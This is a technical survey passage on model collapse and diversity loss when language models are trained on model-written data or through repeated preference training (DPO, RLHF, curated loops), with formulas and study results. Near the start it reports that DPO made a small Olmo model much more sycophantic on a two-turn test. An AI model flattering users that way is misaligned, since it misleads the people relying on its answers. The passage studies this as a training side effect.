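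Averaging scores over more benchmarks does not necessarily show which of two models is more helpful or honest. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tested this with the average of five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, the average correctly predicted the more helpful model 48–54% of the time and the more honest one 56–57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Giving more weight to the most informative questions raised these figures to 62–78% for helpfulness and 75–77% for honesty. The study used reward models instead of human judges, so the figures measure agreement with those models, and "honesty" means what GPT-4 had rated as honest in UltraFeedback.

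Safety needs separate tests. DPO raised the larger Olmo 3.1 Instruct model's win rate by 27.5 points but lowered its average on a set of safety tests from 92.1 to 88.9. For the smaller Instruct model, DPO doubled the win rate and barely changed the safety average or the IFEval score, but it made the model much more sycophantic in Blank and colleagues' two-turn test.

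## Model collapse in repeated training on model-written data

A developer can train a second model on a first model's answers, a third on the second's, and so on. The main risk is model collapse, in which the models first lose rare content and later become inaccurate in general. The best-known experiments on collapse train models to imitate earlier models' output without ranking it, so their results apply only partly to preference training.

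### The original experiment

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, used OPT-125M, the same small model that Tao and Li used as a labeller. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which they had cut into 64-token blocks. The fine-tuned model then wrote a 64-token continuation of every block, and the team trained the next generation on these continuations, which formed a dataset of the same size. They continued for nine generations and repeated the experiment five times.

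The team measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens. Training on the real articles lowered OPT-125M's perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations, trained only on model-written text, were worse by 20 to 28 points. In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. That version used ten passes over the data instead of five, so the real data may not explain the whole difference.

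In the published samples, the model trained on real text continued a passage about the towers of English parish churches by writing more about churches. The ninth-generation model, given the same passage, lost the topic and listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages. In early collapse, a model loses the tails of the distribution, meaning rare words, facts and styles. Average scores may hardly change at this point. In late collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less. They name three sources of error that build up over the generations:

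- **Statistical approximation error:** a finite dataset leaves out some rare content by chance.
- **Functional expressivity error:** the model cannot represent the true distribution, for example when a single bell curve has to fit data with two peaks.
- **Functional approximation error:** the training procedure does not find the best fit, even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

The models generated their text with beam search, which probably made the collapse worse. Beam search looks for the most likely continuation, so rare text disappears at every step even if the model has learned its data perfectly. The student models in most preference experiments sample their answers at random, which preserves more variety.

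### How sampling alone removes variety

A bell curve shows the first kind of error on its own. Draw $n$ numbers from the curve, compute their mean and variance, draw $n$ new numbers from a curve with those values, and repeat. If the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, its expected value shrinks a little each time:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_{t+1}^2 \mid \sigma_t^2\big] = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big)\,\sigma_t^2$$

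The variance shrinks because the numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean. With $n = 100$, the expected variance after 100 rounds is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of its original value.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance constant. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1 as the rounds continue. The average stays constant because the curve becomes very wide in a few runs, while a typical run with $n = 100$ loses almost two-thirds of its variance in 100 rounds.

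Rare answers disappear in a similar way. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples. If it doesn't appear, a model that fits those samples exactly will never write it, so no later generation can recover it.

The loss depends on the ratio of rounds to samples. With 10,000 samples, 99% of the expected variance remains after 100 rounds. Preference datasets often have tens of thousands of pairs, and the loops described earlier ran for only a few rounds, so sampling error should do little harm to patterns that appear throughout the data. It matters more for the answers to a single prompt, because a student usually writes only a few.

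### Adding data instead of replacing it

In their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues discarded the old data in every generation, which real developers have little reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the old data are kept. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new dataset of the same size. The team either replaced the previous data with this dataset or added it to them, then trained a new model from scratch on the result.

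The error on held-out stories rose from round to round when new data replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when new data were added to the old. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original dataset, TinyStories, so even the "real" data in this experiment were model-written, but keeping them in use still helped.

Accumulation was less effective for images. A model that generated faces still got slowly worse, and details such as glasses disappeared.

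Gerstgrasser and colleagues also prove the result for linear regression, with each model fitted to noisy predictions from earlier ones. Let $d$ be the number of input variables, $T$ the number of examples added per round and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. After $n$ rounds, the expected errors are

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\; n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

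When the data accumulate, the batch added in round $i$ makes up $1/i$ of the dataset. Its noise therefore shifts the fitted model $1/i$ as much as it would if the model were trained on that batch alone, and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. The total added error stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds there are.

The amount of data does not explain the difference. The team also considered datasets as large as those under accumulation but generated entirely by the latest model. The error then grows more slowly than with plain replacement, but still without limit. The table gives the errors as multiples of the first round's error.

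| Rounds | Replace | Replace with ever larger datasets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The proof by Gerstgrasser and colleagues assumes that the true relationship is linear, that every round adds the same number of examples with independent noise, and that each model trains on the original data and everything earlier models wrote. They leave filtering by people, as in RLHF, to future work.

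Later work has questioned how reassuring the result is. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, point out that a developer wants each model to be better than the last, which a limit on the damage does not ensure. They also cite Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), who found that collapse can persist unless the synthetic share of the data goes to zero. Under accumulation, that share approaches 100%. This finding is compatible with the earlier result if "collapse" can include an error that has stopped growing but is still higher than it would be with real data alone.

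Text from several models may also slow collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) divided a fixed amount of WikiText-2 among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of OPT-125M. In each of ten rounds, each copy trained on a random share of the pooled output. A single model did best at first because it had all the data, but four models had the best average over the ten rounds. The same was true for GPT-2. This is a reason to take answers from a pool of models, as UltraFeedback does, although the experiment again trained models by imitation and generated text with beam search.

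### What changes when the best answers survive

In all these experiments, each new model learns from whatever the previous one wrote. Preference training, by contrast, favours some answers over others, which can remove variety even with unlimited data and perfect training.

Suppose a model writes two types of answer, A and B, equally often, and people prefer A to B 70% of the time. The model writes two answers to each prompt, people pick the better one, and the next model imitates the winners. If $a_t$ is A's share in round $t$, then

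$$a_{t+1} = a_t^2 + 2 \times 0.7 \times a_t(1 - a_t)$$

The first term covers prompts where both answers are of type A, and the second covers those with one of each. A's share rises from 50% to 60%, 69.6% and 78.1% over the first three rounds, and passes 99% in the tenth. If B answers are wrong, the developer wants this result. But if A and B are two styles of explanation, the loop has almost eliminated a style that people preferred in 30% of comparisons.

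Original data help here too. A's share settles at about 60% if half of each round's training data come from the first model, and at about 88% if only a tenth do.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study this kind of loop in general. A user sees $K$ outputs and picks one of them with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is the output's reward. The next model imitates the picks. When $K$ is very large,

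$$p_{t+1}(x) \propto p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$$

The second formula is the closed form that DPO starts from, with $\beta = 1/t$. Ten rounds of selecting preferred outputs therefore give the same distribution as one ideal round of RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$ and the same reward. With a very large $K$, A's share in the example would reach 70% after one round, 84% after two and 99.98% after ten.

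Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r(x)}$ rises each round of training by at least an amount proportional to the variance of $e^{r(x)}$. The variance then goes to zero, and all the probability ends up on the outputs with the highest reward. If each round mixes in data from the original distribution, the reward still rises above its starting level, but the model stays within a limited distance of that distribution.

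The proofs for curated data assume a model that can represent any distribution, exact training and a reward that never changes. They also leave out rejected answers, which DPO uses. The connection to RLHF still shows that the number of rounds is a poor measure of how much selection has taken place, because a single round with a small $\beta$ can select as strongly as many rounds of choosing preferred answers.

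### Repeated DPO and the choice of reference model

In repeated preference training, a developer must also choose the reference model for each round. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analyse this choice in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, mainly for identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO whose optimum is easier to calculate. They reach the same qualitative conclusions for DPO in an appendix.

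In their model, a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 controls how closely the reference follows the student. With $\alpha = 0$ the reference never changes, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is always the latest student. Suppose that one round adds a fixed amount $g$ to the log-odds of A against B, and that the original reference treats them equally. The log-odds $L$ then follow

$$L_{t+1} = \alpha L_t + g$$

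and settle at $g/(1-\alpha)$. If a single round brings A to 70%, repeated rounds leave it there with $\alpha = 0$. A's final share is 84% with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 99.98% with $\alpha = 0.9$. With $\alpha = 1$, the log-odds grow by $g$ in every round and A takes over completely.

Chen, He and colleagues prove the same pattern for consistent preferences over any number of answers. If the reference is always the latest student, the top answer's probability approaches 100%. An older reference limits this concentration but does not always keep it small. More aggressive updates increase the concentration. In simulations, it also increased when the comparisons included more of the student's own answers.

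Preferences can also form a cycle. People might prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is shorter, and C to A because it is friendlier. A student that always uses its latest version as the reference can then keep shifting from one answer to the next without settling. The team simulated 3,000 rounds on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated answers, and saw both concentration and cycling. Each simulation had only four possible answers and no language model, so it shows how the equations behave, not how fast a real student would change.

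*Self-Rewarding Language Models* and similar methods start each round from the latest student. Standard DPO then uses a copy of that student as the reference, which is the case $\alpha = 1$. The KL penalty limits how far the student moves in each round, but not how far it moves over many rounds. With a fixed reward, four ideal rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ give the same result as one at $\beta = 0.025$.

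An experiment with real models supports the view that the starting point matters. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models a trait such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, emotional tone, then trained them repeatedly on their own output. In their DPO experiments, the latest model wrote the chosen answers and the original model wrote the rejected ones. The superstitious optimism and the mystical tone grew stronger when each round continued from the latest weights, in some runs reaching an extreme. They mostly did not grow when each round restarted from the original model, and in the one exception growth stopped after the second round.

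GPT-4o-mini still rated the DPO models as fairly coherent, but their sentences became very short. This makes the problem harder to notice than the collapse in Shumailov and colleagues' samples. The test was also an unusually direct way to strengthen a trait, because the newer model's answer was always labeled as preferred, without a judge comparing the answers.

With supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where each round restarted from the original model, traits usually faded or stayed the same. One model became more superstitious when it started with 24 examples of the trait, but with 26 the trait almost vanished by the sixth round. Roe and colleagues reran the 24-example case ten times with the same starting model and new random seeds, and the increase never recurred. They used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, so they could have missed slow changes.

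### Several preferences instead of one

A loop that serves several groups of users may keep more variety. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) extends Ferbach and colleagues' loop to two rewards. Each output kept for training is picked by the first reward with probability $q$ and by the second with probability $1-q$. The model then continues to produce outputs that the first reward rates highly and outputs that the second rates highly. The shares of these two kinds approach $q$ and $1-q$ if each reward clearly favours its own kind.

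How far the shares can stray from $q$ depends on "leakage", the extent to which one reward also favours the other's outputs. If $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure the leakage of the two rewards, the first kind's final share $a$ lies in the range

$$\frac{q - \kappa_1}{1 - \kappa_1} \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{q}{1 - \kappa_2}$$

With $q = 0.6$ and both leakages at 0.1, it is between 56% and 67%. Falahati and colleagues show that, in an idealized case without leakage, the result is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard definition of a fair compromise. This solution maximizes the product of the two groups' benefits, each raised to the power of that group's weight.

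The result depends on users choosing from many answers at once. Suppose 70% of users always want A and 30% always want B. If each user chooses from a very large number of answers, nearly everyone finds the type they want, and A's share settles at 70%. If each user sees only two answers, users choose A in 70% of the mixed pairs, as in the earlier example, and B still disappears. With four answers, B's share settles at about 12%.

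Preference training usually compares two answers at a time, and a single reward model or judge often averages everyone's choices, so labellers with different tastes are not enough to preserve variety. The theory also covers only imitation of the winning answers, and it assumes that the two groups' shares of the choices stay constant.

### Instruction-tuned models: uneven gains and wrong majorities

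Luo and colleagues looked for collapse in models that had already learned to follow instructions. They started with verified human data and added prompts that the latest model had written, with verified answers from OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. They then trained the original model again on all the data so far. They did this for five rounds and compared several ways of writing the prompts. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

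| | Original model | Human data only | Human data and ordinary self-written prompts | Human data and Luo and colleagues' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 71.10 | 71.92 | 71.45 | 72.86 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.45 | 44.55 | 43.90 | 45.23 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.22 | 58.45 | 57.56 | 59.19 |

With ordinary self-written prompts, all three models did worse than with the human data alone, so the added data cancelled part of the benefit. However, none of the averages collapsed.

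To understand the averages, Luo and colleagues estimated how well Llama 3 8B had mastered individual skills in GSM8K. After training on the accumulated data, the model was better at some skills it was already good at, such as handling money, but worse at some of its weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling. They call this a polarization of competence. Their explanation is that a model tends to write problems of the kind it can already solve, so each round gives it more practice in its strong areas.

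The paper's own method first finds the model's weak skills and asks the model for problems that require them. It then keeps the problems on which the model's answers disagree moderately. Without the search for weak skills, Llama 3 8B's average was 43.2, slightly below its starting average. With the full method, a smaller Llama model kept improving for nine rounds, with smaller gains each time.

The skill estimates are rough because a language model decided which skills each problem required, and Luo and colleagues describe them as a heuristic. They did not repeat the skill test after training with their own method, so higher averages are the only evidence that it fixed the weak areas. The training was supervised fine-tuning with answers from a stronger model, but a developer could check for the same problem in preference training by comparing scores on each skill before and after each round.

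Polarization can be more severe when a model judges its own answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) studies reinforcement learning that rewards an answer for agreeing with the majority of the model's other answers to the same problem. If most of those answers are wrong, the correct one can disappear, as "Canberra" would in the earlier example of a student that believes Sydney is the capital.

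They calculate how much exploration, meaning any pressure to spread probability over more answers, is needed to prevent collapse. In a simplified version with ten possible answers, an exploration strength below 0.10 always ends in collapse. Above 0.28, the model always returns to an even spread. Between these values, the result depends on how strongly the model favours one answer at the start, so collapse is easier to prevent early.

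Exploration that treats all answers alike can keep the correct answer available but cannot make it the model's most likely answer. When Hwang and Hwang added a bonus for rare answers in a test on mathematics problems, the model solved more problems at least once in 32 attempts but fewer on a single attempt. The value of the extra variety therefore depends on having a way to identify the correct answer afterwards.

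### Narrowing after a single round

A model can lose variety in one round of preference training, without any chain of generations. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, calculate how far this could go. If a share $p$ of people prefer $y$ to $y'$, the ideal result of RLHF or DPO satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

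Suppose 80% of people prefer the first of two answers and the reference model writes both equally often. With $\beta = 0.1$, the student writes the first answer $4^{10}$, or about a million, times as often as the second, so it writes the minority's answer about 0.0001% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, it writes the minority's answer 20% of the time, which matches the share of people who prefer it.

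Training usually stops well before this optimum. In the worked DPO example near the beginning, the margin was 0.3, meaning the chosen answer had become about 20 times as likely relative to the rejected one. The optimum for an 80–20 split is a margin of 1.39. The formula gives the direction training pushes the student, but it overstates how far a typical round will go.

Slocum and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF and asked it for 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. The model often named the doctor Amelia. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, made the stories more varied but also produced nonsense words. Their alternative replaces the KL penalty with two terms that a developer can adjust separately, one that keeps the student close to the reference model and one that rewards variety. This method produced more varied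 stories with fewer nonsense words.

Other measurements show smaller effects that depend on the task. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues in which RLHF made summaries less varied but made no meaningful difference in instruction following.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the stage at which Olmo 3 lost the most variety depended on the data. The sharpest drop came during SFT when two teachers had written the SFT answers, and during DPO when the answers came from more sources. On some tasks, nearly all the lost variety was wrong answers, so the narrowing was an improvement, but on others the correct answers had become more alike. Less varied output does not necessarily mean fewer solved problems, since DPO widened the range of competition problems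 that Olmo 3 Think could solve.

Imitation does not have to narrow a model's range of answers either. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small chat models on people's survey answers and measured how often two answers to the same question were identical. Before fine-tuning, three of the models typically gave identical answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After fine-tuning on enough human answers, all four came close to the human rate. In preference training, more data does not solve the problem, because the optimum itself favours the majority.

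### One round of DPO with new prompts

Shumailov and colleagues' experiment is a poor guide to a single round of DPO. The student keeps most of what it learned in pretraining, and no later model is trained only on its output. DPO also does not refit the student to a sample of answers, so the probability of an answer missing from the data does not automatically drop to zero. If the student's answers later go into another model's training data, Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result becomes relevant, and keeping the older data is a sensible precaution.

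The formulas from Ferbach and colleagues and from Slocum and colleagues apply more directly, because they describe the target of preference training even in one round. Chen, He and colleagues' results on repeated training matter only if the developer trains for more rounds. In that case, Roe and colleagues' experiment suggests restarting from the original model. Falahati and colleagues' guarantee does not apply, since it requires many rounds and a choice among many answers.

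In DPO, the KL penalty covers only the answers in the dataset, so it gives less protection than its name suggests. Other answers can become more likely without any direct penalty, as the unseen answer C does in Xu and colleagues' example.

New prompts add subjects to the data and keep the student from training repeatedly on the same few questions. They do not bring back answers that the student no longer writes or change a judge's preferences. If a judge always prefers bulleted lists, 50,000 new prompts will teach the student to use lists on those questions too.

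A developer can measure the narrowing by having the student write 20 or 30 answers to each of a few hundred prompts before and after DPO, then counting the distinct correct answers. Wrong answers are excluded because removing mistakes also reduces variety. Open-ended requests such as stories have no correct answer, so someone has to read a sample.
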